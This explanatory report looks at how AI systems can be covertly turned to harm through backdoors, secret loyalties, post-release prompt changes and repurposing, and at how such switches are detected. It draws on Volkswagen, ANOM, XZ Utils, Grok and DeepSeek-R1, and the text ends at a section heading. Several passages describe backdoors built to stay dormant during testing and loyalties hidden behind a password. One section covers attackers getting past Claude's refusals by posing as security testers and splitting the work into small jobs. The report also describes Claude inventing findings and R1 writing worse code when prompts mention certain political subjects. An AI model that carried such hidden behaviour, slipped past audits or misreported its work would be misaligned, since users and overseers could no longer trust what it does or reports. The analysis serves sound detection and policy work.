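# Covertly switching an AI system to harmful ends, and how a switch could be detected

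## The ways an AI system can be turned to harm

People can turn an AI system to harm even if it behaves well in every test. Someone may use its existing abilities for an end its makers never intended, hide a mechanism in it before its buyers approve it, or secretly alter it afterward. A covert switch is any concealed means of moving a system from its stated purpose to another. How developers build a system determines where such a switch could be hidden and who could have put it there.

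### How developers build a model, and who can alter it

Most of the systems at issue run on language models, programs that produce text or computer code in response to text. A language model is a network of simple processing nodes. Its weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between nodes and determine how the model responds. Its activations are the values the network computes while processing an input. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over a vast number of examples, so nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights the way an engineer reads source code. As a result, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, security tools can flag a malicious line of code, but harmful behavior learned from data leaves no obvious mark.

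The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data from across the internet, and anyone who publishes on a site they copy can plant material in that data. In pre-training, the model then learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. At this stage the developer's own staff, or an intruder with a staff member's password, could tamper with the data or the saved weights. The next stage, post-training, includes fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or does a specialised job. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than pre-training, so many more people can do it, including customers and anyone who holds a copy of the weights.

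The model then becomes part of a product. The firm or agency that runs the product, called the operator, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The operator may also connect tools, such as web search or code execution. Adding one sentence to the system prompt can change how the product behaves for every user.

Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and answer customers' requests from there. Others publish the weights for download, and distributors who host or repackage the files can alter them before passing them on. Users can try to word their messages so that the safeguards fail. Outsiders can attempt something similar by hiding instructions in a document that the system will read, known as prompt injection.

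The last stage, monitoring and updating, has no fixed end. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that companies keep training their most advanced models after release. A buyer therefore needs provenance, a verifiable record of where a model came from and what has been done to it since. A digital fingerprint of the weights can show that a copy matches the original, but not that the original was free of tampering.

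Opinions differ on which of these people to fear most. Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states, insiders and terrorist organisations, along with AI agents pursuing their own aims. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, ranks the leaders of AI projects above officials and foreign adversaries. The LessWrong essay puts company leadership and states together at the top, arguing that senior executives and technical leads can reach the training infrastructure directly and get around monitoring. These rankings are based on who has the access and the motive, not on counts of known attempts.

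### Four routes to the same harm

Suppose that a finance ministry buys a coding assistant to maintain the software that collects its taxes.

**Repurposing** means using or adapting a system for an end its makers did not intend. It needs no hidden mechanism. For example, the assistant finds flaws in code so that programmers can fix them, but an employee with a grudge could ask it for the flaws in the tax software and keep the list, without altering the model. The assistant's ability is dual-use, meaning it serves both harmless and harmful ends. The assistant may refuse a request that looks hostile, but that refusal comes from fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning can remove it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. In one, researchers undid the safety training of a large downloadable model for under 200 dollars of computing. In another,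 a team removed the protections of a closed model through its developer's paid fine-tuning service. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't prevent this, though removal is far cheaper and irreversible when the weights are public.

A **backdoor**, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately places in a system. It stays dormant until a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger, turns it on. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (2023) notes that a trigger may be a string the attacker inserts or something that already occurs in ordinary input. For example, the ministry's assistant might write sound code everywhere except in files with the tax department's standard heading, where it leaves a weakness in the login check.

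Banerjee and Aarne describe a longer fictional scenario of this kind, set in 2028. Foreign operatives fill public code repositories with poisoned examples, and a popular coding agent trained on them adds subtle bugs whenever it detects signs of American software. The bugs are rare enough to pass for the usual errors in machine-written code. In a more cautious version, the agent adds bugs only when it detects two signs together, such as an American codebase and the name of a particular agency, so the behaviour stays dormant while the developer tests it. The developer finds out after nine months, when nobody can distinguish the safe code from the poisoned code. Banerjee and Aarne consider basic backdoors already feasible.

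**A change after release** means that the ministry's original tests, though still accurate for the version tested, no longer show whether the assistant is safe. For example, the ministry approves the assistant in March. In June, the vendor replaces the model's weights but keeps the product name, a contractor adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to send configuration files to an outside address, or someone connects a new tool. The model the testers examined may have had nothing wrong with it.

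From the outside, this can be hard to distinguish from a backdoor. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial firm's assistant that begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. They list five possible causes: poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted entry in the store of documents the assistant consults, prompt injection, a model update, and weak checks on the tool that executes transactions. They also note that providers update models without notice, so an investigator may be unable to rerun the version that misbehaved.

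**A secret loyalty** is a model's undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or body, its principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as possible principals. It distinguishes these loyalties from overt ones, such as a preference written into a developer's published rules, which critics can read and contest. In the ministry, a secretly loyal assistant might take actions the attacker never chose, such as weakening one module, recommending a favoured supplier for another, and leaving a third alone because a careful reviewer is about to read it.

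A secret loyalty demands much more of a model than a backdoor does. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the model has to represent who the principal is and what would serve that principal, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection, and choose an action accordingly. Banerjee and Aarne thought in 2026 that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency for this, but might gain them soon. The LessWrong essay sets three conditions for catastrophic harm from a secret loyalty. Training must produce the loyalty the attacker intended, the model must be able to conceal it, and the model must be capable enough and well enough placed to do such harm. The essay treats the first condition as met or nearly met, and the second as the least certain. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a model can learn whom to favour well before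 it can scheme on that person's behalf. Both could soon be out of date, because models are changing quickly.

### Two scales for hidden behaviour

No sharp boundary separates backdoors from secret loyalties. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises Kwon and colleagues' scheme, which places them on two scales. The first covers what activates the harmful behaviour, from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to the model's continuous assessment of every situation. The second covers what the model then does, from a single pre-specified action to whatever action the model selects. The ministry's assistant could combine either end of the first scale with either end of the second.

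| | Attacker fixes the action in advance | Model selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow condition** | An ordinary backdoor: a certain file heading appears, and the assistant inserts one known flaw | A loyalty behind a password: the password appears, and the assistant then serves its principal by whatever means fit the task |
| **Broad condition** | A standing bias: the assistant recommends one company's software in every project | A full secret loyalty: the assistant treats every task as a possible opening |

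Many cases fall between these extremes. The survey of trojans separates static payloads, where every triggered input yields the same output, from dynamic ones, where the output is a slightly altered version of what the model would otherwise have produced. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician, but only with users whose extreme views would help that politician if acted on. Because the trigger is a kind of situation rather than a fixed string, the result lies between a backdoor and a full loyalty.

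A model's position on the scales affects how to search for the behaviour. The trigger of an ordinary backdoor could be almost anything, but a searcher who finds it can confirm it with a single run. A loyalty has far fewer plausible principals. The LessWrong essay gives a rough estimate of about 25 who deserve priority, or 500 to 2,000 if one includes every insider with access to training infrastructure. But checking each one takes a lot of work, because the searcher has to compare the model's conduct across many situations to separate favouritism from noise. If the loyalty is behind a password, the searcher may see no sign of it without that password.

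### Three questions and the evidence for each

People discussing a suspect system often treat three separate questions as one: whether the system can do harm, whether it contains a switch, and whether anyone intends to use the switch.

Capability tests check whether a system could do harm. An examiner gives the system a dangerous task, and one clear success shows that it can do that task under those conditions. A failure shows less, because the examiner may have asked badly or the ability may stay hidden until fine-tuning brings it out. This is one reason Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, want auditors to be able to fine-tune the models they examine. The ministry's assistant is almost certainly capable of harm, since software that can repair a login check can also break one. The same would be true of an honest assistant, so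 this capability is very weak evidence of a switch.

An examiner's ability to determine whether an AI system contains a switch depends on what they can access. Black-box access allows them only to send a model inputs and read its answers. White-box access allows them to inspect its weights and activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count access to training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues put it in a separate class, outside-the-box access, along with documentation and internal test results. The distinction is useful because an auditor who has the weights but not the data can look for the effects of poisoning but cannot inspect the poisoned data itself.

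*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box testing, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. It also claims that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which is reasonable for the inputs the auditor tried. But a backdoor activates only on inputs the auditor probably did not try, so Casper and colleagues call black-box methods unreliable for finding one.

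The firm that deployed the fraudulent financial assistant has the logs and system prompts, the provider has the weights and training data, and an outside regulator sees only the assistant's answers. The ministry would be in the firm's position. Its staff could find out whether someone had edited the system prompt, but they would have to ask the vendor whether the weights contain a hidden trigger, and the vendor might be the suspect.

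Finding a trigger that reliably brings out the harmful behaviour is strong evidence of a switch, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there is none. The strength of that weaker evidence depends on how often the search method finds switches that exist. Researchers measure this on "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately given a hidden behaviour. They also need the false positive rate, the share of clean models that a test wrongly flags. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a test catches every one of them but also flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 100 correctly and 999 wrongly, so only about one flagged model in eleven would have a backdoor.

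Evidence of intent lies mostly outside the model, in messages, contracts, access logs and testimony. Even a confirmed switch may not have been planned. *ROSA* (2025), a study of backdoors in conventional software, notes that some are unintentional, such as an access point that a programmer opened for debugging and forgot to close. A hidden behaviour that benefits one named body gives some reason to suspect that body, though a rival could have planted it to cast blame. The tamper-proof logs that Banerjee and Aarne recommend could link a change to a particular account, but showing why the account's owner made the change would still require evidence about that person.

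## Documented cases of hidden functions in deployed systems

Several products already in use have been found to contain functions their users didn't know about. Three well-documented examples don't involve AI: Volkswagen's diesel cars, a messaging app that the FBI secretly ran, and XZ Utils, a small free software package. The AI examples, both from 2025, concern the models Grok and DeepSeek-R1. In the older cases, court records or the code itself show how the hidden function worked and, for the most part, why it was there. In the AI cases, the odd behaviour is easy to document, but explanations for it rest on a company's word or on conjecture.

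### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful exhaust gases, were about to take full effect. Their supervisors concluded that the company could not build a car that met the limits and still sold well. According to the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the company, the supervisors directed staff to create software to cheat the emissions test.

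American regulators measured emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a stationary car runs through a published sequence of speeds. The car's software recognised that sequence and kept the emission controls working properly, so the car passed. On the road, the software cut the controls back, and nitrogen oxide emissions sometimes reached 35 times the American standard.

Volkswagen's software reversed the usual pattern of a backdoor, in which a trigger turns on harmful behaviour. Its trigger was the official emissions test, which turned on the clean behaviour, so repeating the test would only have produced more passes. Federal rules required manufacturers to describe and justify any design element that altered the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. But regulators relied on each manufacturer to list these elements, and Volkswagen left this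 one out.

In the autumn of 2006, some engineers objected to a supervisor in charge of engine development. At a meeting that November, the supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi built similar software into a larger engine. The two companies sold about 585,000 affected vehicles in the United States from 2009 through 2015, including some under the Porsche name.

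The hidden function seems to have damaged some of the cars. In 2012 parts failed in customers' vehicles, and engineers suspected that the software was staying in test mode on the road, which the exhaust system could not withstand for long. They explained this to two supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then made the software better at recognising a test by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during routine maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

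Road tests led to the exposure of Volkswagen's cheating software. In a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars in normal driving and found that two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in the laboratory. Volkswagen staff learned of the results in March 2014. The study did not explain the discrepancy, and for the next 17 months the company blamed causes such as driving patterns and technical faults while appearing to cooperate. California's air regulator ran further tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and American regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told the Californian officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. Two weeks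 later, a supervisor admitted that Volkswagen had installed the cheating software, but falsely implied that he had not known about it before. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the matter public on 18 September.

The admission covered only the smaller of the two engines. Audi had assured the Californian regulator in March 2015 that the larger one did not have the problem, and the regulator approved it for sale the next day. Volkswagen repeated the denial publicly on 2 November. On 19 November, Audi admitted that the larger engine also contained an illegal device, and it admitted more in 2016. Investigators needed months to uncover the second device, even though they had already caught the company once.

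The evidence of intent is unusually good. It includes a May 2006 email in which an engineer warned that the borrowed Audi software served only to beat the test, and accounts of the meetings at which supervisors approved it. About 40 employees deleted thousands of documents as the company prepared to confess, but Volkswagen later recovered many of them. The company pleaded guilty, and the court accepted the plea in April 2017 and imposed a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page for *U.S. v. Volkswagen*. However, the statement of facts was negotiated. The supervisors it describes all ranked below the management board, so it doesn't establish how much the board knew.

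### ANOM, the FBI's messaging app

ANOM looked like a product for people who wanted to avoid the police. According to AFP's *ANOM global phone sting* (2021), the app came on an altered phone with no ordinary calls, texts or location service, and users opened it through a working calculator. The phone could exchange encrypted messages only with other ANOM phones.

The FBI had controlled the system since before the first sale. In March 2018 the authorities arrested the head of Phantom Secure, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals, and the FBI then recruited an informant who was developing a successor. In a sworn affidavit, *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, FBI agent Nicholas Cheviron (2021) states that the informant was facing charges and hoped for a shorter sentence. The informant, the FBI and the Australian Federal Police built a master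 key into the encryption. The system attached this key to every message without the user's knowledge and sent a copy of the message to a server where the authorities could decrypt it.

ANOM copied every message without needing a trigger, except that a geographical limit kept messages sent from phones in the United States from reaching the FBI. It was therefore not a backdoor in the strict sense. It is closer to a secret loyalty, because the whole product served the FBI without its users' knowledge, although the software itself made no choices on the FBI's behalf.

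Distribution began in October 2018 with about 50 phones in Australia, under an Australian court order. The informant passed them to three former Phantom Secure distributors, who sold them through their own contacts. Criminals bought the phones because people they trusted vouched for them, but none of those people had inspected how the messages travelled. *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, reports that by June 2021 distributors had sold more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal groups, and agents had catalogued more than 27 million messages.

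The secret lasted about two years and eight months, until the FBI itself revealed it. An FBI official said that many cases were ready and it was time to make arrests, according to AFP's *What's the price today* (2021). AFP also points to a warrant in a third country that was due to expire on 7 June 2021, and to the FBI's wish to destroy criminals' confidence in encrypted phones generally, which required publicity.

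In March 2021 an anonymous blogger who had tested an ANOM phone called it a scam and reported that it was sending data to servers in Australia and the United States. The post later disappeared. That same month the American authorities shut down a rival service, Sky Global, and the number of active ANOM users rose from 3,000 to 9,000. The blogger's warning did not prevent this growth, perhaps because few customers saw it or because they could not tell it from a competitor's slander.

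Nobody disputes what the FBI intended, since its agents described the operation under oath. The litigation has been about the operation's legality and the people who used or sold the phones. All eight distributors extradited to the United States pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty to Racketeering*). In Australia, two defendants argued that the police had unlawfully intercepted their messages and that courts should exclude the messages from evidence. They lost before the trial judge and the state's appeal court (High Court of Australia, 2025, summary). The High Court then upheld a retrospective law that protects the evidence (iTnews, *High Court upholds retrospective legal fix for AN0M surveillance sting*).

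### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is free file-compression software that many other programs on the Linux operating system depend on. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reported that two releases, from late February and 9 March 2024, contained malicious code. The code interfered with SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, and probably gave whoever planted it a way into those servers.

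Software developer Andres Freund noticed a backdoor in xz/liblzma because his logins had become slow. His message to a security mailing list on 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), describes several weeks of small oddities on machines running an unfinished version of Debian, a widely used edition of Linux. Logins were using too much processing power, and a tool that checks programs for memory errors was reporting faults. He timed a failed login at 0.807 seconds with the new xz release installed and 0.299 seconds without it.

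He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then discovered that the original project's releases carried the malicious code. Hackaday noted that people who read the project's public source code would have seen nothing wrong, because part of the attack existed only in the packaged release and much of the rest looked like test data. The malicious code also seemed to detect some of an investigator's tools and stay inactive while they were running.

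Freund found the backdoor and published his warning before he had worked out what an attacker would have to send to gain access. He could compare a run in which the hidden code was active with one in which it was not, and see where the two diverged. He could do this because he had an older, clean version and because conventional software executes in steps that an engineer can follow. A buyer of a language model often has neither a clean version to compare it with nor readable steps to follow.

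The backdoor caused crashes in some configurations, and the second release contained changes meant to stop them. A contributor to the project had discussed these "fixes" on public mailing lists, much as Volkswagen had presented its revised software as an improvement. Freund concluded that the contributor was probably involved, though he allowed that someone might have broken into the contributor's computer, so he did not report the backdoor to the project. He had sent a preliminary report to Debian's security team when he still thought the problem was in Debian's copy, and he later alerted a mailing list for Linux distributors.

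The malicious releases were in circulation for about five weeks, and mostly pre-release editions of Linux had adopted them. The code was disguised and evaded investigators, which leaves little doubt that somebody planted it deliberately, but doesn't show who did it or what they wanted to do with the access. Freund named no culprit in his message beyond the contributor's account, which could belong to anyone.

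### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that users of the social network X can question publicly. On 14 May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on other subjects, and continued for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reported that it did this when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics.

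Users noticed at once because the bot's replies had nothing to do with their questions. Within two days, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change was made after release and required no training or access to the weights. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that the person responsible had got around its review process for prompt changes.

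xAI's statement is good evidence that a changed prompt caused the replies, because the company had little reason to invent a failure of its own controls. Its claim that nobody had authorised the change is harder to assess. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The company had blamed an unauthorised change for a political incident in February as well, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). One possibility is that an employee acted alone, and another is that the company disowned a change somebody senior had wanted. The public facts fit both. The record of who edited the prompt, and on whose instructions, might settle it, but xAI holds that record.

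A third account came from Grok, which told a user who asked why it kept raising the topic that its creators at xAI had instructed it to, SpaceDaily reported. Chatbots readily produce plausible explanations of their own behavior, so this reply alone would have been weak evidence. In its statement, xAI later confirmed that there had been an instruction but contradicted the suggestion that the company had approved it.

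xAI promised a stricter review process and a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts. Publication lets outsiders look for a suspicious line, provided that the published text is the text the bot actually receives. It doesn't tell them what a line will do. In early July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from the prompt in response. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. If he is right, the effects of an instruction can spread well beyond what its author had in mind, and the baseball replies may be an example. Whoever altered the prompt in May may have wanted a particular answer to questions about South Africa and got it everywhere.

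Grok also drew attention that same month for consulting Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions. The abstract of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* apparently refers to this episode, though it names neither Grok nor Musk. It cites a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views on some politically sensitive queries as a sign that secret loyalties are a practical concern.

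The behaviour alone doesn't show that anyone planted a loyalty to Musk. An instruction in the prompt or training that rewarded agreement with him could produce it. A model might also learn from its training data that Musk owns the company that made it, and treat his opinions as the company's position without anyone intending it to. Rerunning the same questions without the system prompt would help separate the first explanation from the other two, but telling those two apart would require access to the training records. Looking up someone's opinion also falls short of working for that person's interests, though an assistant that adopts the opinion without saying so and passes it to millions of users comes closer.

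The speed of the May episode also shows how much power people have if they control a model after delivery. The dispute over Anthropic's Claude in military systems is about this power.

### Politically sensitive words and DeepSeek-R1's code

*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025), a security newsletter, discusses Grok alongside R1, a Chinese model whose suspected bias is more technical. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025. That November, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

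For CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security and varied only the system prompt. The plain version told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer or a place, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers sent each task five times with each of the 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. They ran R1's weights directly so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers. A second language model rated the security of the code on a scale from 1 to 5. A human checked 85 of these ratings and found that the model had identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of them.

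R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases with the plain prompt, and in 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the baseline, although CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also lowered the quality of the code, although neither they nor the location in Tibet were relevant to the programming tasks.

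The exact size of the Tibet effect is less certain than the headlines suggest. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, from fifty tasks sent five times each, so the 27.2% figure represents 68 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, and all the answers are treated as independent, chance would produce an upward gap this large about once or twice in a hundred comparisons. CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons with the plain prompt, so chance alone could have produced one or two such results. The post reports statistically significant effects for several of the added phrases but doesn't mention a correction for testing so many. It also doesn't say whether the model that rated the code was given the political words, which might have influenced its scores.

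Other results in the same post are harder to attribute to chance. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these refusals, R1 wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then declined in its final answer. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because it must come from the model's weights and not from an outside filter. In a follow-up test, the researchers repeatedly asked for a Uyghur-themed website with user accounts. Every version had severe flaws, and in the example described in the post, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. Versions of a football fan club website had much milder flaws.

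Even a solid link between certain words and worse code would not show why the link exists. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have deliberately trained R1 to comply. R1 could then have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this association could have had the unintended effect of making its code less secure. CrowdStrike compares this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas.

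VentureBeat wrote in *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese regulations. CrowdStrike's data don't support that word. A saboteur would presumably want flaws that a particular attacker could find and use. In CrowdStrike's PayPal example, some of R1's code wasn't valid in the requested programming language, which a customer would discover as soon as the program failed to run. But a planted weakness can be made to look like ordinary incompetence, so clumsy code doesn't rule out sabotage.

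R1's weights are public, so any laboratory can repeat the experiment on the same model, with more answers per prompt and with the political words hidden from the judge. That would test whether the effect is real, but not what DeepSeek's staff intended. Establishing their intent would require the training data and the company's internal messages. Copies of R1 that people have already downloaded keep the same weights, whatever DeepSeek changes in later versions.

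### How the hidden functions came out

| Case | What the system appeared to do | What it also did, and when | How long | How it came out | Evidence on intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Volkswagen** | Meet American emission limits | Cut back its emission controls whenever it did not detect a test | On sale from 2009; public in September 2015 | Road measurements, pressure from regulators, then an employee | Guilty plea, emails, accounts of meetings |
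| **ANOM** | Keep criminals' messages secret | Copied messages to servers under police control, with no trigger | October 2018 to June 2021 | The FBI announced it | Sworn affidavit and court orders |
| **XZ Utils** | Compress files | Interfered with remote logins, probably to let an intruder in | About five weeks in 2024 | A developer looked into slow logins | Deliberate concealment; culprit and aim unproven |
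| **Grok, May 2025** | Answer users' questions | Raised "white genocide" in unrelated replies after a prompt change | A few hours | Users saw the replies | xAI's own statement |
| **Grok, July 2025** | Answer political questions | Consulted Elon Musk's views before some answers | Starting date unclear | Outside observation after release | Several explanations fit |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | Write sound code | Wrote insecure code more often when the prompt contained certain political words | Ten months from release to report | CrowdStrike's tests | CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage unlikely |

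Most cases in the table suggest that hidden functions may usually come to light through ordinary use, independent measurement or insiders. Ordinary use exposed XZ Utils and the May version of Grok, and independent tests exposed DeepSeek-R1's bias. Exposing Volkswagen took both independent measurements and an insider. ANOM is the clear exception, because the FBI chose when to reveal it and the blogger's test apparently changed nothing.

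The generalisation is less impressive than it sounds, because ordinary use, outside tests and insiders cover nearly every way a secret can get out, apart from a confession by whoever runs the system. The routes that never worked are more informative, and official approval is the clearest failure. Regulators certified Volkswagen's cars year after year, and California approved Audi's larger engine a day after Audi had assured officials that it was clean. ANOM faced no comparable approval test, and the AI cases provide little evidence of what a good one would have caught.

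In several cases, noticing something odd was also not enough to explain it. The road tests made regulators rightly suspicious in 2014, but they needed Volkswagen's cooperation to find the cause, and Volkswagen withheld it for well over a year. Freund could investigate without anyone's cooperation because he had the software on his own machine and could take it apart. An outside user of a chatbot such as Grok is in a situation closer to the regulators'.

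A larger problem is that the table contains only functions that somebody discovered or disclosed. Many had side effects that gave them away or nearly did. Volkswagen's software seems to have worn out exhaust systems, the XZ code slowed down logins, and Grok brought up South Africa in reply to questions about baseball. Clumsy functions are easier to find, so these cases don't show that hidden functions are generally clumsy.

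Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 systems contain hidden functions, half of them crude and half carefully concealed, and that people eventually discover 80% of the crude ones and 2% of the careful ones. The public record would then contain 40 crude cases and one careful one. Someone who studied those 41 cases would think that careful concealment is rare, while 49 carefully concealed functions kept working. Records of how long functions stayed hidden have the same bias, because they leave out the functions that are still hidden.

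An AI backdoor that acts once, against a single target, would give people very few chances to notice it. It would not produce a recurring sign like the excess emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars or the slow logins caused by the XZ Utils backdoor. Collecting more exposed cases cannot show how many such backdoors exist or what share of them people detect. Researchers can measure a detection rate only on test models in which they planted the backdoors themselves.

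## Dual-use capability and intent

Repurposing an AI system leaves no hidden mechanism to look for, so the relevant question is how easily people can direct its ordinary abilities at a harmful goal.

### A drug generator with its scoring reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small company in North Carolina that looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 it was invited to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons about how people might misuse drug-design software. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, prepared for the talk by trying to misuse the software themselves. They published the result in 2022.

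The company's software generates molecules and scores them. Normally, a useful predicted effect on the body raises a molecule's score and predicted toxicity lowers it. Urbina and Ekins changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity also raised the score. In less than six hours, on a computer from 2015, the software produced 40,000 candidates that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and many others were new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

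The company needs good toxicity predictions to make safe drugs, but the same predictions can guide a search towards poisons as well as away from them. Removing that dangerous ability would have made the software worse at finding safe drugs.

Urbina and Ekins didn't make any of the 40,000 molecules they had designed, however, or check whether anyone could. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that something possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought it premature to regulate such software before anyone had shown that it makes weapons easier to develop.

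Ordinary drug development partly supports her view. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer-aided cancer drug design, notes that generating a molecule costs almost nothing compared with evaluating it. It also describes a drug candidate that bound its target extremely tightly, but the developer stopped the trial in its first phase, reportedly because the drug behaved too variably in patients' bodies. The comparison slightly overstates the case for the objection, since a poison doesn't have to be safe. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University accepted that practical obstacles remain but thought a rapid supply of candidates could still speed up a weapons programme.

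The experiment therefore shows that one early stage of the work could now be done very quickly, at least by this team. Urbina and Ekins had their own software and had already used it to look for medicines that act on the same part of the body as the nerve agent, so an outsider would have needed longer.

Among other precautions, they and their co-authors suggested requiring users to apply for access and using an online interface to limit which molecules a user receives and how many. Developers of general-purpose models now use similar controls, though people have found ways around them.

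### Harmful work presented as legitimate

A user can redirect a general-purpose model with plain-language instructions, without changing its scoring. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that did this in September 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state, but the report doesn't give the evidence for this attribution. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

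Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms and telling Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, none of which could see the wider plan. Real security firms request the same jobs. The difference is that they have the consent of the organisation they are testing, and Claude could not check for that consent from inside the conversation.

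Based on the pace and pattern of the requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. The estimate probably excludes the work of building the software that coordinated the operation.

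The group relied mostly on standard security tools that anyone can obtain. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups might now be able to run operations on this scale. It may be right, but one campaign by a well-resourced group is weak evidence. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The account comes from one company, which can observe only its own service and names no victim who could confirm it.

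Anthropic's systems eventually detected the group because its activity was so sustained, peaking at several requests a second. The company spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Misuse has continued since. Anthropic published another report on misuse in September 2026, and the report's entry in Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 GTG designations.

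### One model under two levels of safeguards

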